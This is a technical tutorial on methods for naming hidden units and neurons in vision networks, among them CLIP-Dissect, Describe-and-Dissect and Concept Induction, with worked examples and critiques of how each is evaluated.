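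The case for a segmenter is stronger where no suitable masks exist. For a network that recognises bird species, La Rosa and Gilpin compared human masks from ADE20K's everyday scenes, a segmenter with a fixed vocabulary, and CAT-Seg with lists of species, colours and body parts. With ADE20K, some units got names such as "pool table" and "car". The fixed segmenter put "bird" in every name, which was correct but uninformative. In a study, 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in a name were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The averages were 1.51 for ADE20K, 2.59 for the fixed segmenter and 4.30 for CAT-Seg. The fixed segmenter scored higher when participants rated whether the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions (3.83 against 3.32), probably because "bird" fits most highlighted regions in pictures of birds.

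### What a missing concept looks like

The output rarely makes it obvious when the right name is missing from the vocabulary. The clearest sign is that Network Dissection leaves a unit unnamed because its best IoU is below 0.04. But a unit that responds to nothing recognisable also goes unnamed, and only the unit's most activating images can help to distinguish the two cases.

When the label set lacks a unit's concept, the unit often gets the nearest available label. Bykov and colleagues studied a unit in an ImageNet classifier that INVERT labelled "African chameleon". ImageNet has no label for writing on a picture, although earlier work had found that classifiers trained on it respond to Chinese watermarks. The researchers put Chinese text on 50 ImageNet pictures and Latin text on another 50, and added a label for each. INVERT then labelled the unit "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99.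 The unit has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so the first label would have hidden a spurious cue.

When the concept set has no label for what a unit detects, a formula can list concepts that seem unrelated. Mu and Andreas found a unit named "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The three have little in common except vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. In their sample, 28 of the 88 units they judged meaningful had names of this kind. A reader who saw only the names could easily mistake these units for polysemantic ones.

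The remedy is to look at the images, guess which concept is missing and add it. Adding a concept to INVERT requires some labelled examples, Network Dissection requires outlines, and an open-vocabulary segmenter requires only the phrase. La Rosa and Gilpin added missing concepts for a unit named "trade name" that seemed to respond to shop windows. When they ran CAT-Seg again, the new concepts entered the formula and the IoU rose. A wrong guess usually does little harm, because the search drops a concept that doesn't improve the overlap. However, every addition can change how the segmenter labels uncertain pixels, which can alter the masks of other concepts on the list, so the names of other units need checking again too.

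## Matching units to an open word list with CLIP

Oikarinen and Weng's CLIP-Dissect compares each unit with CLIP's scores for whole images, so it doesn't need an open-vocabulary segmenter to produce a mask for each concept. It normally uses the same list of 20,000 common English words for every network.

### CLIP-Dissect in three steps

1. Score every probe image against every word with CLIP. For N images and M words, the scores form a table P with N rows and M columns. The column for a word is its concept vector.
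2. Pass the same images through the network and record the unit's activation on each. For a channel, take the average over its activation map. These N numbers form the activation vector q.
3. Compare q with every column of P and give the unit the word with the highest similarity.

The table P does not depend on the network under study, so the researcher computes it once and reuses it for every unit. On one graphics card, CLIP-Dissect named all of the about 3,900 units in five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds. The original Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same layers.

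### Four ways to measure similarity

Oikarinen and Weng tried four similarity functions for step 3. The simplest is cosine similarity,

sim(m, q) = (Pₘ · q) / (‖Pₘ‖ ‖q‖),

where Pₘ is the column for word m. It does badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 50,000 images. One word has a CLIP score of 0.30 on those 100 images and 0.20 on the rest, while another has 0.22 and 0.14. The first word fits the active images better and also stands out more from the background. But its cosine similarity is 0.067, compared with 0.070 for the second word, because the 49,900 inactive images make up nearly all of ‖Pₘ‖.

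Rank reorder uses only the order of the CLIP scores:

sim(m, q) = −‖q′ − q‖ₚ.

Here q′ contains the same activations as q, rearranged so that the image with the highest CLIP score for the word gets the highest activation, the next image gets the next highest, and so on. If the images have the same order by CLIP score as by activation, q′ equals q and the similarity is zero, its maximum. Oikarinen and Weng set p to 3 and used the 5% of images that activate the unit most.

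WPMI, short for weighted pointwise mutual information, looks only at the set B of the 28 most activating images:

sim(m, q) = Σ log p(m|x) − λ log p(m), summing over the images x in B.

The method computes p(m|x) by multiplying each of image x's CLIP scores by a constant a, taking the exponential, and dividing by the total over all words. The first term is high if the word fits every image in B. The second term lowers the score of words that also fit the top images of other units in the layer, since p(m) is the product of p(m|x) over a unit's top images, averaged over those units. The constant λ sets the size of this penalty.

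WPMI treats the 28th image as full evidence and the 29th as none, although the right number of images may differ from unit to unit. SoftWPMI instead gives each image a weight w(x), the probability that it belongs in B:

sim(m, q) = Σ log(1 + w(x)(p(m|x) − 1)) − λ log p(m), summing over all probe images.

An image with a weight of 0 contributes log 1 = 0, and an image with a weight of 1 contributes log p(m|x), as in WPMI. Oikarinen and Weng lower the weight from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and set it to 0 for all others. The value inside the logarithm can't fall below 1 − w(x), so a single image that fits the word badly does not rule the word out.

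### SoftWPMI on four images and two words

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and the vocabulary contains only "crosswalk" and "street". The CLIP scores and weights below are invented. The probabilities follow from the scores with a = 10, the value Oikarinen and Weng used for SoftWPMI.

| Image | CLIP scores (crosswalk, street) | Probabilities (crosswalk, street) | Weight for unit A | Weight for unit B |
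|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk, close up | 0.26, 0.30 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Crosswalk with cars | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Empty road | 0.10, 0.32 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Beach | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For unit A and "crosswalk", the first image gives 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 − 1) = 0.46 and the second gives 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 1) = 0.60. The other two images each give 1, so the product is 0.276. The same calculation for "street" gives 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.384. Because "street" has the higher product, unit A would be labelled "street" if fit were the only criterion.

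For unit B, the products are 0.114 for "crosswalk" and 0.546 for "street". Averaging over the two units gives p(crosswalk) = 0.195 and p(street) = 0.465. With λ = 1, unit A's scores are

- crosswalk: ln 0.276 − ln 0.195 = 0.35
- street: ln 0.384 − ln 0.465 = −0.19

so its name is "crosswalk". Unit B's scores are −0.54 and 0.16, so its name is "street". The penalty changed unit A's name because "street" fits both units while "crosswalk" fits mainly one. The beach picture shows a side effect of the probabilities: neither word fits it, yet each gets 0.5, because the words on the list always share the full probability between them.

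### How good the names are

Oikarinen and Weng compared the four functions on the output units of an ImageNet classifier. The two accuracy columns below use the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary. The last column uses the 20,000 common words, and they used a language encoder to measure how close the chosen word was in meaning to the class name.

| Similarity function | Correct names, ImageNet photographs | Correct names, average of four probe sets | Closeness in meaning, average of four probe sets |
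|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 15.9% | 10.4% | 0.258 |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 68.4% | 0.426 |
| WPMI | 87.0% | 61.2% | 0.448 |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 76.8% | 0.453 |

SoftWPMI clearly outperforms WPMI with the class names, but only barely with the common words. WPMI may look slightly better than it is in these results, because Oikarinen and Weng chose its settings to work best on the output units of a ResNet-50.

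Hidden units have no known correct names, so two evaluators judged the names of 500 random units from two networks. For each unit, they said whether the name matched the ten most activating images. Counting "yes" as 1, "maybe" as a half and "no" as 0, the average was 65.5%. Because "maybe" answers add to this average, it can differ from the share of units with a good name, although it is often read as that share. The average ranged from 41.0% in one of the later layers of a scene classifier to 81.5% in the first layer of an ImageNet classifier. In a larger survey, online raters gave CLIP-Dissect's names an average of 3.57 out of 5 and words picked at random 2.61, so a middling rating is weak evidence that a name fits.

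Both studies showed people only the top ten images. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled from the top 1% or 5% of images instead, many were only slightly related to the name. Names of colours fit these wider samples better than names of objects did, partly because a probe set has few images of any one object.

CLIP-Dissect could name bird units, as well as dog-breed units, using CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of birds or dogs. It identified the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. For example, it named the output unit for the little blue heron from pictures of animals such as dolphins. This is useful when the probe images are incomplete, but it also means that a name may be impossible to check against the images used to choose it.

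### Wrong, vague and repeated names

Step 3 always returns a word, so CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit in the first layer of ResNet-152 "music" even though human annotators found no clear concept for it.

Other names are too high-level. Oikarinen and Weng found a unit named "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and one named "underwater" that probably detects blue, a mistake the human annotators also made. CLIP-Dissect entirely missed the meaning of another unit, which activates on white backgrounds. CLIP scores the whole picture, and averaging a channel's activation map discards information about where the channel was active. If most of the striped things in the top images are zebras, there is little basis for choosing between "zebra" and "stripes".

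Many units can also get the same name. In an early layer of ResNet-50, at least four units were named "snorkeling", probably because they respond to blues and greens. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and can combine information from all of them even in the first layer. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 units were named "green". A shared name may be correct, especially in early layers, but it hides any differences between the units.

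### When to leave a unit unnamed

The usual way to avoid forcing a name on a unit is to require a minimum similarity score. Oikarinen and Weng chose 0.16, the lowest threshold at which evaluators gave the names above it an average score of 0.75. Names below the threshold still averaged 0.53, so the cut-off also removes many acceptable names. After applying it, 77.8% of units in an ImageNet classifier and 69.7% in a scene classifier still had names.

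A cut-off of 0.16 may not suit other studies, because the scores depend on the probe images and the vocabulary. Dorszewski and colleagues therefore used each layer's average score as its threshold. They studied four transformers with 12 layers of 768 units each, and on average kept between 309 and 331 names per layer. The thresholds averaged 0.21 for DINOv2 and 0.17 for the other three models.

Setting the threshold at the average makes layers and models easier to compare, but it removes roughly half the names however good or bad they are. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide when one model has more interpretable units than another. DINOv2 would have kept more names under a fixed threshold. The 1,450 different words that remained across all the models included some odd ones, such as "itinerary", "slashdot" and "aaa".

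Neither kind of threshold shows how many plausible names a network would get if it had learned nothing. Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, using a model that other researchers had trained on about 600,000 frames from one child's head camera, together with what adults said to the child. Their probe images included pictures of 200 kinds of object, and their vocabulary had 30,427 words. CLIP-Dissect assigned slightly under half of the 200 object names to units in the trained model and about 28% to units in a copy with random weights.

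Ke and colleagues also show units in the infant model with spurious names, next to the pictures that activated them most. To find out which names were real, they took the best-scoring unit for each object name and gave the network four pictures, one of them showing the object. The unit was most active on the right picture 77.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For objects that the adults had never mentioned, the figure was 76.8%. The test was not fully independent, because the pictures came from the same dataset as some of the probe images. But it is still much better evidence than a high similarity score, since it measures how the unit responds when the object appears.

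A threshold doesn't help if CLIP can't match images to words in the subject area. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) applies the same three steps and SoftWPMI to breast X-rays, but replaces CLIP with an image-text model for mammography.

### Methods that write a phrase

A single word often can't describe a hidden unit. Oikarinen and Weng tried joining pairs of words from the 100 that best matched each unit, but the search was slow and the results were inconsistent. Other researchers use a model to write the description.

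Hernandez and colleagues did this in 2022 with MILAN. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) explains that they trained an image-to-text model on human descriptions of 20,000 units. For a new unit, MILAN takes the active regions of the 15 most activating images and writes the description with the highest WPMI. According to a peer reviewer's summary reprinted in *SC4ANM* (2025), MILAN's descriptions agreed with human annotations better than the baselines did, including on other kinds of networks and tasks.

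However, agreement with those annotations is a weak test. When Bai and colleagues treated them as the correct answers, labelling every unit "depictions" scored higher than any naming method. MILAN's own descriptions can be similarly vague. In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) applied MILAN to 512 units in CLIP's image encoder, and it described 168 of them as "text".

FALCON (Kalibhat et al., 2023) labels a unit with a set of words drawn from the captions of a large image-text dataset, which places it between methods that pick from a word list and methods that write a phrase. It crops images to the regions where the unit is active and compares them with similar images that barely activate it. The comparison can remove words for things that merely appear alongside the concept, but the cropping makes it easy to miss concepts that involve the whole scene. *Contrastive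 Semantic Projection* (2026) also uses contrastive examples to label neurons.

FALCON names only the units it treats as interpretable. When Hoang and colleagues ran it on the first 100 output units of an ImageNet classifier, it named 11. It labelled the unit for harvestmen, a relative of spiders, "people, person, harvestman" and the scorpion unit "swatch, carpet, iii".

Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, combines existing models without training a new one:

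1. Add crops of the most active regions to the probe images, then select the images and crops that activate the unit most.
2. Write a caption for each with BLIP, an image-captioning model.
3. Ask a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for five descriptions of what the captions have in common.
4. Generate ten pictures from each description and run them through the network.
5. Choose a description by combining two measures: how strongly its pictures activate the unit and how closely they resemble the original top images.

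Bai and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings from online workers. For ResNet-50, the descriptions averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, and workers chose them as the best of four 50.9% of the time. Most of this quality comes from the captions and the summary, since in a separate test, generating pictures to choose between the five descriptions raised the average only from 3.84 to 3.97.

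Longer descriptions don't prevent repeated labels. In one layer of a satellite image classifier, 41.65% of the units got the label "fishing". Removing all these units didn't change the accuracy on any class. They may have been hardly active on satellite images and got their label from the everyday photographs that Bai and colleagues had added to the probe set.

### Showing the images to a multimodal language model

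A language model that accepts images can replace the separate captioning and summarising steps. From a unit's 50 most activating images, Hoang and colleagues keep the 36 that CLIP rates as most alike. They arrange these in a grid and ask GPT-4V what concept the images share. Because the filter discards images that don't fit the main group, it can hide a second meaning of a polysemantic unit.

They got an interpretable label for 99 of the first 100 output units of an ImageNet classifier. Some of these labels were inexact. For example, the units for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads were all labelled "sharks". The unit for the tench, a freshwater fish, was labelled "people holding fish", which could describe what activates the unit better than "tench" does if most of the tench photographs show anglers with their catch.

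Hoang and colleagues also tested these names against similar concepts. A language model lists concepts of the same general kind, and an image generator makes 50 pictures of the named concept and 50 of the similar ones. The score uses the AUROC formula, with the pictures of similar concepts as the negatives. One CLIP unit scored 0.984 for "nfl team merchandise" against merchandise from other sports, such as tennis. Random pictures would have been a much easier test, since almost any sports-related name would have passed.

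*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, uses a simpler version of this approach. A model writes one short sentence from at most five top examples, then uses it to tell held-out examples from random ones. In early results, adding heat maps of where the model under study was attending raised F1, a score that penalizes both missed examples and false matches, by about 0.2.

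### The strongest recent methods

Bai and colleagues' raters judged descriptions against the top images, the same images that Describe-and-Dissect describes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the correlation between the named concept's presence and the unit's activation over all the images in ImageNet's validation set. Online workers marked whether images showed the named concept, for 100 units from each of two classifiers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together.

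| Method | How it gets a name | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | Fits concept scores to the full range of activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Picks a word with SoftWPMI | 0.160 |
| MAIA | A language model inspects, generates and edits images | 0.125 |
| INVERT, limited to one concept | Picks a label by AUROC | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions and summarises top images | 0.120 |

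The method that people preferred on top images came last over all images, although the bottom three are nearly tied. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that descriptions based on top images are often too specific to cover weaker activations, and that language models occasionally produce very poor ones. They ran Describe-and-Dissect with a small Llama model instead of GPT-3.5, which may have affected its result. All the correlations are low, so even the best single concept leaves most of a typical unit's behaviour unexplained.

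In its full form, Linear Explanations (2024) describes a unit as a weighted sum of concept scores, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. The scores come from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. Half of the results behind the averages also used SigLIP to correct the workers' mistakes, which could favour Linear Explanations. But the method also came first on both classifiers without that correction.

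The strongest candidate among methods from 2025 and 2026 is in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026), which names sparse autoencoder latents in the vision encoder of a multimodal language model. They show the model the five images that most activate a latent, strengthen that latent inside the encoder, and ask the model what it sees. The answer therefore reflects both what the images have in common and the latent's effect on the model.

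To test each description, they generated pictures from it and compared the latent's activation on those pictures with its activation on random photographs. For Gemma 3's encoder, the AUROC was 0.838 when they strengthened the latent and used the top images with heat maps, and 0.791 when they used the same images without strengthening the latent. Strengthening it over a blank white image, without the top images, gave 0.675.

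The blank image does help avoid naming an animal when a latent responds to the background behind it. A model that looks at the top images often makes this mistake, as in "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" for a latent that seems to respond to branches. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents in a second model, InternVL3, whose two kinds of description differed most in fit. Descriptions based on the top images with heat maps named an animal for 125 latents that the blank image had linked to a background. The combined method still made this mistake for 117 of them. Hiding the inactive parts of the top images reduced the number from 125 to 19, even without strengthening the latent.

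Ferrando and colleagues' main comparison does not include CLIP-Dissect or Linear Explanations, so it doesn't show which of the three methods is best. Their method also requires an encoder connected to a language model that can describe what it receives, which an ordinary image classifier lacks. For a classifier's units, Linear Explanations has better evidence than CLIP-Dissect, but CLIP-Dissect is a fast way to get a first set of names.

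## Deriving names from an ontology

Concept Induction, which Dalal and colleagues used to label neuron 1 "cross_walk", finds names by a logical search through an ontology rather than by CLIP-Dissect's similarity scores.

### Concept Induction step by step

1. Record the neuron's activation on every probe image and find the maximum.
2. Put the images with at least 80% of the maximum in a positive set P, and those with at most 20% in a negative set N. Leave out the images in between.
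3. Link each image to the Wikipedia class hierarchy by matching its object tags exactly to class names.
4. Search for a class expression E that is true of every image in P and of no image in N. If there is none, keep the expressions that come closest.
5. Name the neuron after the expression with the highest coverage.

An expression can be a single class or a combination. For example, neuron 49 got the name "footboard, chain", which covers only images that show both. Coverage is the fraction of the selected images that the expression sorts correctly,

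coverage(E) = (|Z₁| + |Z₂|) / |P ∪ N|,

where Z₁ is the set of positive images for which the tags and the hierarchy together imply E, and Z₂ is the set of negative images for which they don't.

A program called ECII does the search, using a heuristic to avoid trying every possible expression. DL-Learner, an older program, can handle richer descriptions of the images, but it is too slow for a hierarchy of two million classes.

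The method doesn't need outlines of objects, but people still have to tag the objects. It treats an image as having no crosswalk if nobody tagged one.

### From neuron 1 to "cross_walk"

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the work, gives details for neuron 1. The neuron's maximum activation was 10.90, so P contained the images with an activation of at least 8.72 and N those with at most 2.18. ECII's best expression was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994, although some positive images don't seem to show a crosswalk. The third-best expression, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 0.993.

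These scores are so close partly because there are fewer positive images than negative ones. Suppose P has 12 images and N has 1,000. A class that covers nine positive images and three negative ones sorts 9 + 997 = 1,006 of the 1,012 images correctly, so its coverage is 0.994. But a class that covers no images still gets 1,000 / 1,012 = 0.988.

High coverage is therefore weak evidence for a name. Dalal and colleagues named 50 of the 64 neurons (the other 14 never activated) and tested the names on new pictures from Google Images. They counted a name as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron. Average coverage was about 0.99 for both the 20 confirmed names and the 30 others. One name, "flooring, fluorescent_tube", had a coverage of 1.000, but only 38% of its pictures activated the neuron, compared with 33% of the pictures for other names. Another name, "paper_towels,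 jar", had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 pictures activated the neuron.

### Error margins

Even a confirmed name can be a poor guide to what an activation means, because other things may also activate the neuron. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) therefore measures how often each neuron activates on images without the named concept, a percentage it calls the error margin.

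The follow-up also clarifies what counts as activating. The original paper gives the threshold for the Google pictures as 80% of the neuron's maximum, but neuron 1's median activation on the held-back crosswalk pictures was only 4.13, less than half of 8.72. The follow-up lists the same percentages for most neurons under "activation above zero", which fits the data much better. A name can therefore pass the original test even if its pictures activate the neuron only weakly.

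Dalal and colleagues checked the error margins, which came from Google pictures, on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K. The photographs' existing tags were too incomplete, so they first paid online workers to add the missing ones. The table shows how often two neurons activated on images that didn't contain the concept in each neuron's name. A central reservation is the strip that separates the two directions of traffic on a road.

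| Activation, as a share of the neuron's maximum | "cross_walk", Google | "cross_walk", ADE20K | "central_reservation", Google | "central_reservation", ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 28.2% | 21.5% | 85.0% | 44.9% |
| Above 20% | 6.8% | 16.4% | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| Above 40% | 1.5% | 9.8% | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| Above 60% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.8% |

The Google estimate was too low only at the highest threshold for "central_reservation", but at three of the four thresholds for "cross_walk". Perhaps ADE20K has more road scenes that resemble crosswalk photographs.

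Dalal and colleagues conclude that the error margins hold on ADE20K and are often better there. Of their 132 comparisons, 72 showed significantly fewer false activations on ADE20K than on the Google pictures. A final test on the combined results gave a p-value below 0.000001, but it adds almost no evidence because it included only the 72 comparisons that already favoured the conclusion.

The bigger problem is how they interpret an error margin. The neuron named "buffet" has an error margin of 12.4% for activations above 20% of its maximum, and they take this to mean that at most about 12.4% of its detections are wrong. However, the error margin is the fraction of images without a buffet that activate the neuron. A user wants to know the concept share, the fraction of activating images that show the concept. This also depends on how common the concept is:

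concept share = ρh / (ρh + (1 − ρ)f),

where ρ is the fraction of all images that show the concept, h is the fraction of those images that activate the neuron, and f is the error margin. For "cross_walk" and activations above zero, h is 0.888 and f is 0.282. If half of all images show a crosswalk, the concept share is 76%. If only one in 100 does, it is 3%.

Raising the threshold reduces f, but it also reduces h. For example, neuron 1's median activation on crosswalk pictures was 38% of its maximum, so a threshold of 40% would miss more than half of them.

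Requiring several neurons to activate together works better than relying on one. Neuron 22, one of several named "skyscraper", activated for 54.9% of pictures without a skyscraper. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 activated together for only 29.1% of those pictures, and for 95.4% of pictures with a skyscraper. Also requiring neuron 26 to activate reduced these figures to 13.1% and 80.6%.

### Names at several levels of WordNet

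Concept Induction gives a neuron one name at one level of generality. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) used WordNet to study several levels at once. Like Bykov and colleagues' INVERT, it added WordNet's broader terms, such as "canine", "carnivore", "mammal" and "animal", to ImageNet's classes, such as "Husky", so nobody had to relabel the images.

HINT links the labels to neurons in three steps:

1. For each image and concept, measure how much each position in a hidden layer affects the network's output for the concept, and keep the positions with the strongest effect.
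2. Train a linear classifier to tell the positions kept for one concept from those kept for other concepts and from the background.
3. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to this classifier.

The third step uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team. For a neuron d, HINT repeatedly picks a random group of other neurons, S, and compares the classifier's output L with and without d:

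contribution of d = average over positions of | average over groups S of (L with S and d − L with S) |.

This gives a neuron credit even if it is useful only in combination with others. But because the formula takes absolute values, a neuron whose activity counts against "mammal" can score as high as one whose activity counts for it. The score ranks neurons by importance to a concept, so the sign needs checking before using the concept to name the neuron.

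In a deep layer of VGG-19, a standard ImageNet classifier, neuron 445 contributed the most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". The network's training labels included none of these words. The classifier for "mammal" had an F1 of only 0.04 in an early layer but about 0.8 in the deep layer. Some links were less intuitive. Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier also responded to car wheels.

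To test the links, Wang and colleagues trained "animal" classifiers on only the highest-ranked neurons and used them to locate birds in photographs. With the top 10% of neurons in one layer of VGG-16, the predicted box was close enough to the correct one in 66.6% of images. With 80% of the neurons it was 64.8%, so a small group was enough. In ResNet-50, using 80% of the neurons instead of 10% raised the figure from 60.2% to 80.2%, which suggests that the information is spread over many more neurons. The test supports the link between a group of neurons and "animal", but doesn't show that "animal" is the right name for any one of them.

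HINT can't find a concept that is missing from the hierarchy, or one more specific than an ImageNet class. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, work downwards from broad labels instead. They note that such labels can be made with little effort by grouping related classes, which can be done automatically for ImageNet using WordNet's broader terms. They first train a model that represents each labelled concept, such as "contains vegetables", as a vector. A sparse autoencoder then splits these vectors into narrower, unlabelled concepts, such as "contains onions".

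For ImageNet, CLIP supplied the names of the narrower concepts. Twenty people judged these names and accepted 67.9% of them as examples of the broader concept or as other names for it, compared with 4.0% of randomly chosen words. When shown an image that the method had assigned to a narrower concept, they agreed that it showed the named thing 54.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random images. The names therefore usually fit the hierarchy, but they describe individual images less reliably.

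### An ontology of measurements

Object tags are little help if a network responds to the background. Earlier research found that some agricultural image classifiers could often identify the class from 20 × 20 pixel patches, most of which contained little or no plant. On a dataset with two classes, crops and weeds, accuracy was between 85.6% and 92.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, November 2026) builds ontologies from image measurements to find out what the neurons respond to in such patches. It covers five datasets and four types of network.

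An image-analysis program measured 338 properties of each patch, including its edges, textures and colours. The researchers divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made every interval a subclass of that measurement. For example, a patch with a value of 0.1225 on one texture measurement belongs to the class "0.105 to 0.150". These ontologies are much smaller than Wikipedia's, and the researchers used DL-Learner instead of ECII, with up to 60 seconds for each search. They chose positive and negative images with the same 80% and 20% thresholds, but left out images with zero activation.

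They then tested each description on held-out images. A description passed if the images that fitted it activated the neuron significantly more than the others did (p < 0.05), with a Cliff's delta of at least 0.33. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random image that fits the description activates the neuron more than a random image that doesn't, minus the probability that it activates the neuron less. A delta of 0.33 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67, so a description can pass even if it leaves most of the neuron's behaviour unexplained.

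Dalal and colleagues could test the descriptions from 48,013 of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements, and 13,164 of those descriptions (27.4%) passed. The pass rate was highest for edges (64.5%), followed by Gabor filters (60.9%), which measure stripes of a given width and direction, and Tamura features (48.5%), such as coarseness and contrast. It averaged 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest ones, as one would expect if deep layers respond less to simple textures.

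The study doesn't show whether the neurons respond to colour. The researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, which families of measurements to test in which layers. It recommended colour histograms only for early layers, and the researchers didn't examine those layers. This is a significant gap because soil and leaf colour are obvious background cues in farm photographs. The shape measurements produced only the description "Thing", a class that includes everything.

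More descriptions also didn't mean more reliance on the background. The pass rate was lowest (19.2%) for a cassava dataset where classifiers relied heavily on the background, and highest (40.5%) for a sugarcane dataset where they relied on it moderately. A neuron can respond to a texture even if the network doesn't use that response to choose a class.

Measurements are easier to obtain and more exact than object tags, and anyone can recompute them. But "a value between 0.105 and 0.150" is hard to picture, so someone still has to look at the patches and describe what they have in common.

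### The hierarchy inside CLIP-type models

CLIP is trained without an ontology, but its embeddings place some concepts closer together than others. In March 2026, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues turned these distances into hierarchies and compared them with curated ones (*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*). They studied 13 models, nine of them versions of CLIP.

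1. For each class in a dataset, average the embeddings of its images, its text descriptions or both.
2. Join the two most similar classes or groups under a new parent, and repeat until a single tree contains all of them.
3. Give each parent the name of the WordNet entry with the closest embedding, without using any name twice.
4. Compare the tree with three ontologies: SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago.

Step 4 replaces every parent with the narrowest class in the ontology that covers all its members. A link in the tree scores 1 if the ontology places the narrower class one or two levels below the broader one, 2/d if it is d levels below (for d above 2), and 0 if no path connects them. The consistency score is the average over all links.

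The models' average scores across datasets were 0.863 to 0.887 against SUMO, 0.863 to 0.888 against OpenCyc, and 0.769 to 0.793 against Yago. Most links therefore agree fairly well with the ontologies, but some groups are strange. One model of images from ten everyday classes grouped birds and deer under "avifaunal", a word for bird life. Another link placed "equine" (horses) below "canine" (dogs).

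Schwalbe and colleagues also found that the image and text trees of the same model differed by 0.56 to 0.65 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Two random trees with 1,000 classes differ by about 0.54. The text trees matched the ontologies slightly better than the image trees did, by 0.015 on average, but the image embeddings identified classes much more accurately (74% compared with 52%).

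Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between identifying classes accurately and organising them as people do. The correlation between accuracy and consistency with the ontology was −0.46 for SUMO, −0.22 for OpenCyc and −0.30 for Yago. But these figures combine datasets that differ in difficulty and subject. When results are averaged for each model, the most accurate model, a version of SigLIP, also has the highest consistency with SUMO and Yago. The trade-off may therefore come partly from the datasets.

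The trees are also a poor summary of how the models classify large sets of images. On ImageNet, choosing the closest class directly gave 67.5% accuracy, but starting at the top of the tree and choosing the closest branch at each step gave 18%. On a dataset with ten classes, the figures were 86.6% and 82%.

CLIP scores can't replace an ontology's "is a" relations for naming units. Every dog is a mammal, but a picture that scores high for "dog" may not score high for "mammal". Someone who wants names at several levels should label the specific classes with CLIP or by hand, then add the broader ones from the ontology.

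### Is the naming itself explainable?

Dalal and colleagues argue that Concept Induction is explainable by nature, unlike CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4, which they compared it with. The claim has some merit, because a name from Concept Induction can be traced to image tags, while a CLIP score comes with no list of reasons. Anyone who doubts the name "cross_walk" can list the positive images, look up their tags and see which images the name covers. If the name is wrong because of a missing tag, they can add the tag and run the search again.

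But the logic starts only after people have tagged the images and a program has matched the tags to classes. Exact matching loses a tag if the hierarchy spells it differently, and it can't separate two meanings of a word. For example, one neuron got the name "pillar, stretcher". In furniture, a stretcher is a bar between the legs of a chair, but a Google Images search is likely to return hospital stretchers. The name failed the test on new pictures, but that may be because the pictures showed the wrong kind of stretcher.

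The search is also less transparent than the logic, because a reader can check that an expression covers the images it should but can't easily check whether ECII missed a better one. For neuron 1, the coverage of crosswalks and bushes differed by 0.001, so a few missing tags could have changed the name. In the agricultural study, a language model chose which measurements to test, which brings back the kind of black box that the method is supposed to avoid.

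The derivation explains why the program chose a name, not why the neuron activates. The name "flooring, fluorescent_tube" had a derivation as easy to follow as that of "cross_walk" and had higher coverage, and only the new pictures showed that it was a bad name.

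## Naming directions instead of single neurons

A name like "flooring, fluorescent_tube" may fail because the search missed a better one, or because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things, so it has no good name. A larger vocabulary doesn't help with a polysemantic neuron, but a direction that combines several neurons may still respond to only one thing.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

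The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It spreads each concept across several neurons, so each neuron responds to several concepts. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three concepts. A dog produces the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and snow (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to dogs and snow, and the second to cars and snow. Each of the three directions therefore has a single correct name, but neither neuron does.

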